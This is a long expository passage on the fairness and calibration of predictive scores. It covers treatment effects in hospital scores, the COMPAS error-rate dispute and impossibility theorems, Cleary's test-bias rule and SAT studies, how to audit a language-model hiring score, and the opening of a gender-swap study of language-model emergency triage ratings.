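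Suppose two groups have 100 patients each, and every patient has a 40% risk of death without treatment. The score correctly gives all of them a 40. Treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat 20 patients in the first group, 36 of the 100 die. If they treat 80 in the second group, only 24 die. The score seems to be 4 points too high for the first group and 16 points too high for the second, although it was right about everyone's risk without treatment.

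Treatment can also hide a real error. Suppose the untreated risk in the second group is actually 50%, and doctors treat 40 of its 100 patients. Ten of the treated patients and 30 of the others die. The death rate is then 40%, which matches the score exactly.

To avoid both problems, Neher and Wolfson compare the scores with the outcome each patient would have had without the treatment, not the actual outcome. Nobody can observe this for treated patients, so they estimate it by combining a model of how untreated patients fare with a model of who gets treated. The method works if either model is right, but it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This often fails in ordinary hospital data, where a doctor's impression of a patient may go unrecorded. The assumption is much safer in a randomized trial, and Neher and Wolfson's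 example is a trial of two heart attack drugs, with one drug as the reference instead of no treatment. An analysis of intensive care would also need a reference treatment, because every patient there gets some treatment.

The effect is sometimes small. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) varied how well statins, which lower cholesterol, worked in the population used to check a risk model. When the drugs worked better than the model assumed, the model seemed to overestimate risk more, but the change was modest and visible only among people at higher risk. The test varied how well the drugs worked, not which groups received them, so the effect could still be larger where access to treatment is unequal.

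Treatment could explain the gap in intensive care only if Black patients received better care than white patients, which Sarkar and colleagues consider unlikely in light of other research. If Black patients received worse care, the score's real error would be even larger than it seems, because fewer of them would have died with equal care. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the care-management program had changed the illness measures and ruled out a large effect.

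An employer can run into the same problem if managers assign mentors to new employees with low scores and the mentors help some of them succeed. The low scores will then look too pessimistic. If mentors go mainly to members of one group, that group will succeed more often than other employees with the same scores, even if their chances were equal when they were hired. To distinguish the effect of mentoring from miscalibration, the employer needs a record of who had a mentor.

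## COMPAS: equal meaning across groups, unequal error rates

COMPAS is a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It became one of the best-known examples of alleged bias in an algorithm, even though the same score meant nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants, unlike the hospital, loan and intensive care scores, which could mean different things for the two groups.

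COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

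### Two readings of the same data

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies.

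They then calculated two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people marked higher risk among those who do not reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share marked low risk among those who do.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Marked higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
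| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, of those marked higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, of those marked low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica's charge of bias rests mainly on the two error rates. Northpointe replied that the test was equally predictive for both races, and that unequal error rates were a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that equal scores did go with similar reoffending rates at all ten levels. Among defendants with a 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. (A 7 does not stand for a 70% chance, so this shows equal outcome rates at each score, not calibration in the strict sense.)

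Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion. In the low-risk category, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 53% and 56% at medium risk and 73% and 75% at high risk. Black defendants reoffended slightly more often in every category, so these differences don't suggest that the score exaggerated their risk. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of reoffending.

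The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, which measure how many of the defendants who did not reoffend were marked higher risk. Among defendants marked higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by that measure white defendants were misclassified slightly more often.

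ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake with likelihood ratios, the factor by which a higher-risk mark multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so ProPublica concluded that a white defendant marked higher-risk was more likely to reoffend than a Black one. But white defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 to 1 compared with 1.06 to 1. Multiplying each group's starting odds by its ratio gives odds of about 1.45 to 1 for white defendants and 1.71 to 1 for Black defendants, which correspond to the 59% and 63% in the table.

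### Objections to the data

Flores and colleagues also object that ProPublica forced a three-category score into two categories. When they counted only high scores as high risk, the false positive rates fell sharply, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of possible thresholds, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the disparity.

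They also object that ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial, while Northpointe developed the reoffending score for people on probation or parole. That is a good reason not to assume that the score is as accurate in Broward County as elsewhere, but the county did use it on these defendants.

ProPublica's two-year dataset also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces this to a data processing error and puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The reoffending rates that both sides quoted are therefore probably too high. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders do not change it. The false negative rate covers only reoffenders, so it changes only if the extra reoffenders' scores differ from those of the others.

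COMPAS scores did mean different things for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. This sex disparity received far less attention than the racial error rates, although it is a clearer failure of group calibration.

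### Why equal meaning produces unequal errors

A simplified example shows how both sides could be right about race. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of people marked high-risk and 20% of those marked low-risk reoffend. Each mark means the same thing in both groups, but more people in A are marked high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked high-risk | 600 | 300 |
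| Reoffend, of those marked high-risk | 360 | 180 |
| Reoffend, of those marked low-risk | 80 | 140 |
| Base rate | 44% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 560 (43%) | 120 of 680 (18%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 440 (18%) | 140 of 320 (44%) |

Chouldechova derived the general relationship. Let p be the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it correctly marks high-risk, it wrongly marks (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

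FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this is 0.786 × 0.667 × 0.818, or 43%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless there are no false positives or no reoffenders are flagged. If the score missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate in A would still be 1.67 times that in B, because p/(1 − p) is 1.67 times as high in A.

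This result concerns a single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one for the scores themselves. They ask for three properties:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can have all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, both as fractions. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate:

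(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Even approximately satisfying all three properties requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

In the example, treating the marks as scores of 60 and 20 makes them calibrated. Reoffenders then average 52.7 in group A and 42.5 in group B, while non-reoffenders average 37.1 and 27.1.

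When groups have equal base rates, a score can have all three properties but does not necessarily have them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it can by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score, which does not distinguish one person from another.

### Which property should a score have?

A judge has to decide before anyone knows who will reoffend, which is a strong argument for equal meaning across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a score of 7 should mean the same for Black and white defendants. They also argue that evening out the error rates by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment.

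Defendants have reason to care about the error rates. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's. In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the computer scientist Nathan Srebro argues that error rates should be equal because otherwise one group bears the consequences of the algorithm's uncertainty.

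Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates affect penalties under a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. If the minimum is no jail time, the Broward rates would make a Black non-reoffender about 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white one. Differences in criminal records explain only part of this. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of being rated higher-risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova accounted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

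The harm from an error depends on what happens to people above the threshold. Some agencies use risk scores to offer services, so a person wrongly flagged as high risk may receive extra help. In hiring, a high score is good for the applicant. If the marks in the example predicted success at work, the employer would reject 18% of the applicants from A who would have succeeded and 44% of such applicants from B, even though a high mark meant the same chance of success in both groups.

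Equalizing the error rates has drawbacks too. Chouldechova calculated that matching Black defendants' false positive rate to white defendants', while keeping the PPV equal, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. If the PPV were allowed to differ instead, a higher-risk mark would imply a different chance of reoffending for each group. ProPublica reports that when Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races, 69% of Black defendants marked higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants.

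Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest reducing the harm from errors by changing what happens to defendants rather than changing the score. If courts replaced money bail with electronic monitoring, for example, a false positive would not put anyone in jail unnecessarily.

### Error rates depend on who is in the group

A difference in error rates does not show that a score treats equally risky people differently. Suppose police arrest another 1,000 people from group A, each with a 20% chance of reoffending, and the score correctly marks all of them low-risk. Group A's false positive rate falls from 43% to 18% (240 of 1,360), and its false negative rate rises from 18% to 44% (280 of 640). Both rates now match group B's, although the original defendants' scores and treatment have not changed.

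This happens because error rates average over everyone in a group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold, so they are a poor test of whether the score itself is biased. They still describe who is harmed by the score's mistakes. A defendant who would not have reoffended is harmed by a high-risk label even if the group's distribution of risk caused the error.

### What equal meaning can miss

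A score can be calibrated even if it leaves out individual information, so leaving that information out for only one group can discriminate without breaking calibration. Suppose the people who run the scoring system ignore individual records in group B and give everyone in it a score of 32, the group's base rate. Group A's scores remain 60 and 20. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but if judges detain everyone with a score above 30, they will detain all of group B. That includes 700 people with a 20% risk, while people in group A with the same risk go free.

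Checking calibration separately by group would not reveal this, but checking AUC or false positive rates by group would, because group B's AUC falls to 0.50 and its false positive rate rises to 100%. For COMPAS, the AUCs are nearly equal, so they give no sign that the score separated Black defendants less well than white ones. However, Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a full assessment is not possible because Northpointe has refused to disclose the details of its formula. A swap test that changed only a defendant's race would not resolve this either, because COMPAS does not use race.

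Like the hospital score, COMPAS may have label bias because it predicts new arrests rather than new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same offense, a score of 7 means less actual crime for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The same problem can affect the inputs. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) points out that a criminal record can reflect earlier unjust treatment, which can then affect a score even if the score does not use race. The record may still predict future arrests accurately, particularly if that treatment continues.

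### How much unfairness has to remain

The incompatibility results show that some unfairness must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin give an equation for scores that are calibrated for everyone together and predict a yes-or-no outcome. In terms of groups A and B, it is

imbalance + group miscalibration = Brier score × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders)

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Group miscalibration is the difference between their outcome rates at the same score. Both are weighted totals, with the most weight where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget." This budget is zero if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows.

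In the original example, with scores of 60 and 20, the Brier score is 0.196. Group A makes up 58% of reoffenders and 45% of non-reoffenders, so the budget is about 0.025. All of it is imbalance, because the scores are calibrated in both groups. Giving everyone a 38, the overall base rate, would remove the imbalance but raise the Brier score to 0.236 and the budget to 0.030. The whole budget would then be group miscalibration, because 44% of people in A and 32% in B would reoffend.

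Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they trained their own models on the COMPAS data. Models with more inputs were more accurate and had less total unfairness. Standard methods for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and also increased the total. Unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, so the total can be small even when both are large. The equation also doesn't determine which kind is worse.

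The conflict can disappear when the outcome is not just yes or no. Suppose an employer measures performance from 0 to 100, applicants are spread evenly over that range, and a CV reveals only whether someone belongs in the upper or lower half. The employer scores everyone in the upper half 75 and everyone in the lower half 25. Suppose also that group A makes up 90% of applicants at every performance level in the upper half and 10% at every level in the lower half. Then applicants who score 75 have an average performance of 75 in both groups, and applicants who perform equally well get the same score whichever group they belong to.

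This example, adapted from one by Elzayn and Goldin, depends on a large jump in scores, with applicants who will perform at 49 and 51 getting scores 50 points apart. The conflict returns if average scores at any two performance levels differ by no more than the levels themselves and if one group's share of applicants never falls as performance rises.

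## Admission tests: how to check a score against later performance

College grades also measure performance on a scale, usually from 0 to 4 in the United States, and colleges record them for every student who enrolls. Since the 1960s, researchers have used grades to check whether students from different groups with the same admission test score earn the same grades in college. Their methods also work for a hiring score.

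### Cleary's rule

The standard definition of test bias comes from Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), an Educational Testing Service report that became a journal article in 1968. An analyst fits a single line to all students' data to predict college grades from test scores. The test is biased for a group if these predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. For example, if the line predicts an average grade of 3.0 for students with a certain score, but members of one group with that score average 2.8, the test overpredicts their grades. Cleary noted that people are more likely to call a test "unfair" when its prediction is too low.

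The rule resembles group calibration but uses average grades instead of success rates. The test score doesn't have to be a percentage or a grade, because the line converts it to a predicted grade.

Cleary applied the rule to the SAT, a widely used US admission test, with Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Most colleges kept no record of race, and some had too few Black students for an analysis. At the first college, two people independently sorted students by race using identification photographs, and Cleary compared the results with a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. At the two eastern colleges, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the test overpredicted Black students' grades, so by Cleary's definition it was slightly biased in their favor. Cleary warned against drawing general conclusions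 from three colleges.

### What later SAT studies found

Much larger studies have since found the same direction of error for Black students, and a larger error for men. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a study by the College Board, which owns the test, used data on 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The researchers fitted a common line within each college and averaged the errors for each group. In the table, a positive number means that students earned higher first-year grades than predicted, and a negative number means lower grades.

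| Group | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from high school grades | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| White | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Hispanic | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Black | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| A parent with a graduate degree | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

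With the SAT alone, the gap in prediction error between women and men is 0.28 grade points, compared with 0.17 between white and Black students. High school grades overpredict Black and Hispanic students' college grades by more than the SAT does, so a college that relied on school grades alone would make larger errors for these students. Marini and colleagues call the errors minor when colleges use both measures. First-year grades have a standard deviation of 0.81, so the errors are small compared with the differences between individual students. But an error that affects a whole group in the same direction can still matter near an admission threshold.

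The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Overall, 79% of Black students and 84% of white students returned for a second year, but the difference almost disappeared among students with similar scores. Of those who scored 1000 to 1190 out of 1600, 81% of Black students and 80% of white students returned. So Black students earned lower grades than white students with similar SAT scores but were about as likely to return. Men in this score range earned lower grades than women and were also less likely to return (77% compared with 82%).

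National averages can also hide large differences between colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, reanalyzed College Board data from 176 colleges. Among students with average test scores and high school grades, women earned 0.15 grade points more than men, and Black and Hispanic students earned 0.19 and 0.10 less than white students. But at many colleges the gap between two groups was as large as 0.25 in one direction or the other, and at some it reached 0.50 for students with very high or low scores. At one college, the prediction lines for Black and white students were nearly identical. Chance and differences in the mix of students did not explain all of this variation. A college therefore can't assume that the national pattern applies to its own students, and an employer can't assume that a vendor's audit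 of other companies' applicants applies to its own.

### Selective colleges

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,620 students at several of the most selective US colleges, a group that includes the Ivy League, Stanford and MIT. It compares students with an SAT score of 1400 who were alike in high school grades, family income and other characteristics. Students from underrepresented racial groups, mainly Black and Hispanic students, had first-year grades 0.11 points lower than other students. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to get at least one grade of C+ or below, as 24% of all students did. Grades were 0.07 points lower for students whose parents had not gone to college and 0.03 points lower for students from less advantaged high schools, though the latter gap was too small to distinguish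 from zero.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the tests show "no calibration bias", by which they mean that scores do not underpredict the performance of disadvantaged students. This answers the common criticism that admission tests understate the ability of students who could not afford coaching. Cleary's rule is stricter because it also counts overprediction as bias. By that rule, a 10-point difference in how often students struggle is evidence that the same score means different things for different groups.

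The comparison also differs slightly from Cleary's, because it holds many characteristics equal besides the score. A college that looked only at scores would need a comparison that holds only the score equal.

### If the grades are biased

Cleary's rule uses college grades as the correct measure of performance. Suppose two groups with equal test scores learn equally much, but instructors grade one of them 0.1 points too low. The test will then overpredict that group's grades, so under the rule it counts as biased in the group's favor. If the group's test scores are also too low by a matching amount, the predictions will agree with the unfair grades, and the test will count as unbiased. The hospital score had this problem when it accurately predicted costs that understated Black patients' illness.

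Grades can differ for other reasons too. Marini and colleagues note that some groups may take more courses with strict grading. If men take more of these courses than women, part of the gap between them reflects their choice of courses rather than the test. Aguinis and colleagues list further possibilities, including unequal mentoring and stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Marini and colleagues say the sources are difficult to isolate and probably act in combination.

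### How measurement error creates a gap

Even an unbiased test can fail Cleary's rule if it is imprecise and the groups have different averages. A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take equivalent versions of a test many times. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, and the rest is luck. The best estimate of a person's true score combines their result with the average of their group:

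expected true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose reliability is 0.8 and the average scores are 70 in group A and 50 in group B. An applicant who scores 75 has an expected true score of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 74 in A, but 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 in B. The expected true scores differ even though the test treats every individual in the same way, because true scores near 75 are rarer in B, so a larger share of the B applicants who score 75 got there by luck. If later performance follows true scores, the test will overpredict B's performance.

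*Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) calls this estimate the Kelley estimator. It is exact when true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, and otherwise the best straight-line approximation. Because of the same effect, a manager who rated everyone's true ability perfectly would rate B employees 4 points below A employees with the same test score, and an analyst who trusted the test might accuse the manager of bias.

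*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the gap when a score has both random error and bias, which implies that their effects can cancel. Suppose the test in the example also takes 5 points off everyone in group B. A group B applicant who scores 75 would have scored 80 without the deduction, so their expected true score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74, the same as in group A. The test now passes Cleary's rule because of the 5-point bias against group B.

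If groups A and B have the same average score but the test is less reliable for B, high scores overstate B's ability relative to A's and low scores understate it. For example, if both groups average 50 and reliability is 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, a score of 75 implies an expected true score of 72.5 in A and 65 in B, while a score of 30 implies 32 in A and 38 in B.

For the SAT, random error probably explains little of the gap between Black and white students. Aguinis and colleagues report a reliability of 0.91 for both the reading and math sections. In Marini and colleagues' sample, the groups' average total scores were 130 points apart, so among students with the same observed score, the expected gap in true scores is about 12 points. In Friedman and colleagues' data, a 100-point difference in SAT scores is associated with a 0.17-point difference in first-year grades, before adjusting for other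 characteristics. At that rate, a 12-point gap corresponds to about 0.02 grade points, compared with the observed gap of 0.17. This estimate is rough because it combines different samples. If the groups differ in an ability that affects grades but that the SAT doesn't measure, that difference could add to the gap in the same way as random error.

A language model's rating of a CV could be much less reliable than an SAT score. An employer who measured its reliability by how closely repeated runs agree would tend to overestimate it, because comparing runs would not reveal errors that the model makes every time. The employer also cannot simply adjust each applicant's score toward their group's average, since employment law restricts using group membership to adjust test scores.

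### Auditing a hiring score

The employer with a score from 0 to 100 can check it against one-year reviews in five steps:

1. Name the outcome and the time span before looking at any results. "Good performance" is too vague, but "a rating of good or better at the review 12 months after the start date" is specific enough. The employer also needs a rule for people who leave before the review. If weak employees in one group tend to quit early, ignoring them will make that group look more successful.
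2. Keep fresh data. Nobody should have used the people in the audit to write the prompt, choose the model or fit a correction. The scores should come from the same model, prompt and scale that the employer uses for hiring. Managers shouldn't see them, because a manager who knows that someone scored 90 may write a better review.
3. Group the scores into bands, such as 70 to 79, and fix the bands in advance. Check each group's average score within a band. If A's scores in this band average 78 and B's average 72, A should have a success rate about 6 points higher even if the score is calibrated in both groups.
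4. Compare success rates by group within each band, with an interval around each rate and around the difference between them.
5. Fit a regression of the outcome on the score, the group and the interaction between them. This uses everyone's data at once and shows whether the gap changes with the score.

The employer also has to decide which groups to compare. The largest error may affect a less obvious group than one defined by sex or race, such as older applicants who changed careers. Neher and Wolfson propose a method for finding such groups. It finds the characteristic along which predictions and outcomes diverge most, splits people by it, and repeats this within each part until no further split is statistically significant. They tried it on six models that predict death after a heart attack, and found that calibration and other measures of performance differed most consistently by age,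 sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. Differences found in small groups can be due to chance, so the employer should check them on new data.

### How many people the audit needs

If 75 of 100 people in a band succeed, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.085

or about 8 points either way. The true success rate could easily be 70% or 80%. The difference between two groups is even less certain. If 80 of 100 people in A and 70 of 100 in B succeed, the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points. The audit would not rule out equal rates, but it would not rule out a gap of 20 points either.

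To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 70% reliably, the employer needs about 290 people per group in that band. "Reliably" here means an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal. The calculation is

people per group = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

With 100 people per group, the chance of detecting this gap is less than 40%. To detect a gap of 5 points instead of 10, the employer needs about four times as many people, nearly 1,200 per group instead of 290. Having 290 people from each group in each of ten bands would require 2,900 people per group. Few employers hire that many people for similar jobs.

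Testing many bands also produces false alarms. If the score means the same thing for both groups in all ten bands, there is a 40% chance that at least one band will show a statistically significant gap. This is another reason to fit a regression, which combines the evidence from all the bands.

### What the coefficients mean

The simplest version of the regression is

success rate = b0 + b1 × (score − 75) + b2 × G + b3 × (score − 75) × G

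where G is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. Subtracting 75 makes b2 the gap at a score of 75. Without this step, b2 would be the gap at a score of 0, which few applicants get. The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which A's success rate was always 10 points above the score and B's was always 10 points below it.

| Coefficient | What it measures | If the score is calibrated in both groups | If A is 10 points above the score and B is 10 below |
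|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | A's success rate at a score of 75 | 75% | 85% |
| b1 | Rise in A's success rate for each extra point | 1 point | 1 point |
| b2 | B's success rate minus A's at a score of 75 | 0 | −20 points |
| b3 | How much more B's success rate rises for each extra point than A's does | 0 | 0 |

If b2 and b3 are both zero, a score means the same thing for both groups, but it may still be too high or too low for everyone. Full calibration therefore requires the right values of b0 and b1 in addition to Cleary's rule, which concerns b2 and b3.

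The interaction, b3, matters when the groups' lines are not parallel. In Friedman and colleagues' data, grades rose by 0.112 points per 100 SAT points for students with a college-educated parent, but by only 0.079 for those whose parents had not gone to college. The second group's shortfall in grades therefore grew from 0.035 points at a score of 1300 to 0.068 at 1400 and 0.100 at 1500. When the lines cross, one group does better at low scores and worse at high ones, so the average gap could be close to zero. But an audit needs a lot of data to estimate an interaction precisely. If b3 is not statistically significant in a small sample, the employer should look at its interval before treating it as zero.

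A straight line can predict success rates below 0% or above 100%. Analysts often avoid this with logistic regression, which models the natural logarithm of the odds of success. They can convert the score to the same scale. For example, a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which becomes 1.10. A calibrated score then has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the two group coefficients should again be zero. Since few readers think in log odds, the employer should also report each group's predicted success rate at a few scores, including the hiring threshold.

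Other characteristics, such as education or experience, do not belong in the main regression. Adding them changes the question from what a 75 means to what it means among people who also share those characteristics.

### Outcomes only for the people hired

So far, the employer in the example has hired everybody. If the employer hires only some applicants, only those people have reviews, and the audit can show a gap between groups that isn't there or hide a real one.

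Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B score 75, and half of each group do well in an interview. The employer hires all of the A applicants but only the B applicants who did well in the interview. The table shows two possibilities for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same chances as A | Group B, lower chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a strong interview | 90% | 90% | 75% |
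| Success rate with a weak interview | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Success rate of all applicants with a 75 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Success rate of those hired | 75% | 90% | 75% |

In the first case, a 75 means the same for both groups, but the audit suggests that the score underrates B by 15 points. In the second, the score overrates B by 15 points, but the audit finds no difference.

The SAT studies face the same problem, since a college has grades only for students who were admitted and chose to attend. Friedman and colleagues note that students admitted with unusually low scores must have had other strengths. Their comparison between groups is still valid if those strengths are related to scores in the same way in each group. Similarly, Aguinis and colleagues state that selection does not distort the coefficients if it depends only on information in the regression and if the straight line fits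 both applicants and students. Neither team could fully check its condition.

Researchers may also disagree about admission tests partly because they study different populations. Friedman and colleagues found that at the most selective colleges, test scores predicted first-year grades much better than high school grades did. Elaine Allensworth's University of Chicago study found that high school grades were the better predictor of college graduation. She told The Brown Daily Herald in *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024) that her study considered high school students in general, before colleges had selected them. The two studies also used different outcomes, so selection may be only part of the explanation.

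The best remedy is for the employer to hire some of the applicants it would otherwise reject, chosen at random, though this costs money and the employer may refuse to do it for demanding jobs. In the first case in the table, suppose the employer also hires 10 of the 50 B applicants with weak interviews, chosen at random, and 6 of them succeed. Counting each hire once gives 51 successes out of 60, or 85%. But each of the 10 randomly chosen hires represents 5 applicants, so the employer can count each of them five times, which gives the correct result of 45 + 5 × 6 = 75 successes out of 100.

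Employers can also apply such weights to past hiring decisions, without an experiment, if they recorded everything that influenced the decisions. Weighting fails if they never hired anyone from group B with a weak interview, because they then have no performance results to represent those applicants. They can still calculate the range of possible success rates. If 45 of the 50 people hired succeeded, the success rate for all 100 applicants must be between 45% and 95%, depending on how the other 50 would have done. That range is too wide to be much use for a decision, but it shows how little the data can establish. Employers could also limit the audit to high scores if they hire almost everyone who gets one, but the audit would then not cover lower scores.

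### What the audit cannot show

If an audit finds that success rates are 10 points lower in group B, it does not show why. The cause could be measurement error, harsh reviews, less training after hiring, or information missing from CVs, and each calls for a different response. If B employees get less training, for example, changing the score would not fix that. Equal success rates don't show that the score is free of error either, since random error and a deduction of 5 points can cancel each other out.

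The audit also doesn't measure how well the score ranks people. Marini and colleagues found that the correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades was 0.44 for Black students and 0.50 for white students. This difference could occur even if one line predicted both groups' grades without bias, for example because grades and scores vary less in one group. Selection also affects the correlation. In Aguinis and colleagues' data, the correlation between SAT scores and grades was 0.37 among enrolled students and an estimated 0.47 among everyone who could have applied. An employer who calculates the AUC only for the people it hired may also underestimate how well the score ranks applicants.

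The audit also can't show whether the review was the right outcome to predict. A larger sample would make the success rates more precise, but it would reproduce any bias in the reviews. To check for that bias, the employer needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the same managers, such as work samples graded by other people who don't know who produced them. If the two measures give different results for group B, someone still has to decide which is closer to what the employer means by good work.

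## Emergency triage: swapping a patient's gender and checking outcomes

In a swap test, the tester changes only a demographic detail in the input, such as a person's gender, and sees whether the score changes. This test needs no outcomes, whereas an employer who wants to check a hiring score against reviews has to wait a year for them. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran both a swap test and an outcome check on language models that rated how urgently emergency patients needed care. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did badly on the swap test but well on the outcome check.

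### Two checks on the same ratings

The patient descriptions came from the 2011–2019 emergency records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They listed age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names that fit each patient's gender and race. They then made a second version of 9,346 of the 9,368 descriptions, changing only the gender and the name. The other 22 involved complaints such as prostate problems, where a swap makes no sense.

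Five models each rated all 18,714 descriptions with four different prompts, producing 374,275 usable ratings. They used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The study tested ratings of text rather than real triage, where a nurse can also see how a patient looks, moves and breathes.

A model passes the swap test if, for every description,

level(description, woman) = level(description, man)

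*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also compares two prompts that differ only in their demographic wording. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests details other than gender by adding a single phrase to a neutral description, for example that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter.

Group calibration compares different patients who got the same level. Since urgency levels are not percentages, Young and Matthews checked only for equal outcome rates:

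P(admitted | level k, woman) = P(admitted | level k, man), for every level k

They counted transfers to other hospitals and deaths as admissions. The table shows the results for the standard prompt. A ratio above 1 means a model more often rated the female version less urgent.

| Model | Pairs whose level changed | Female version less urgent, relative to the reverse | Largest admission gap at any level |
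|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 2.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 2.6 points |
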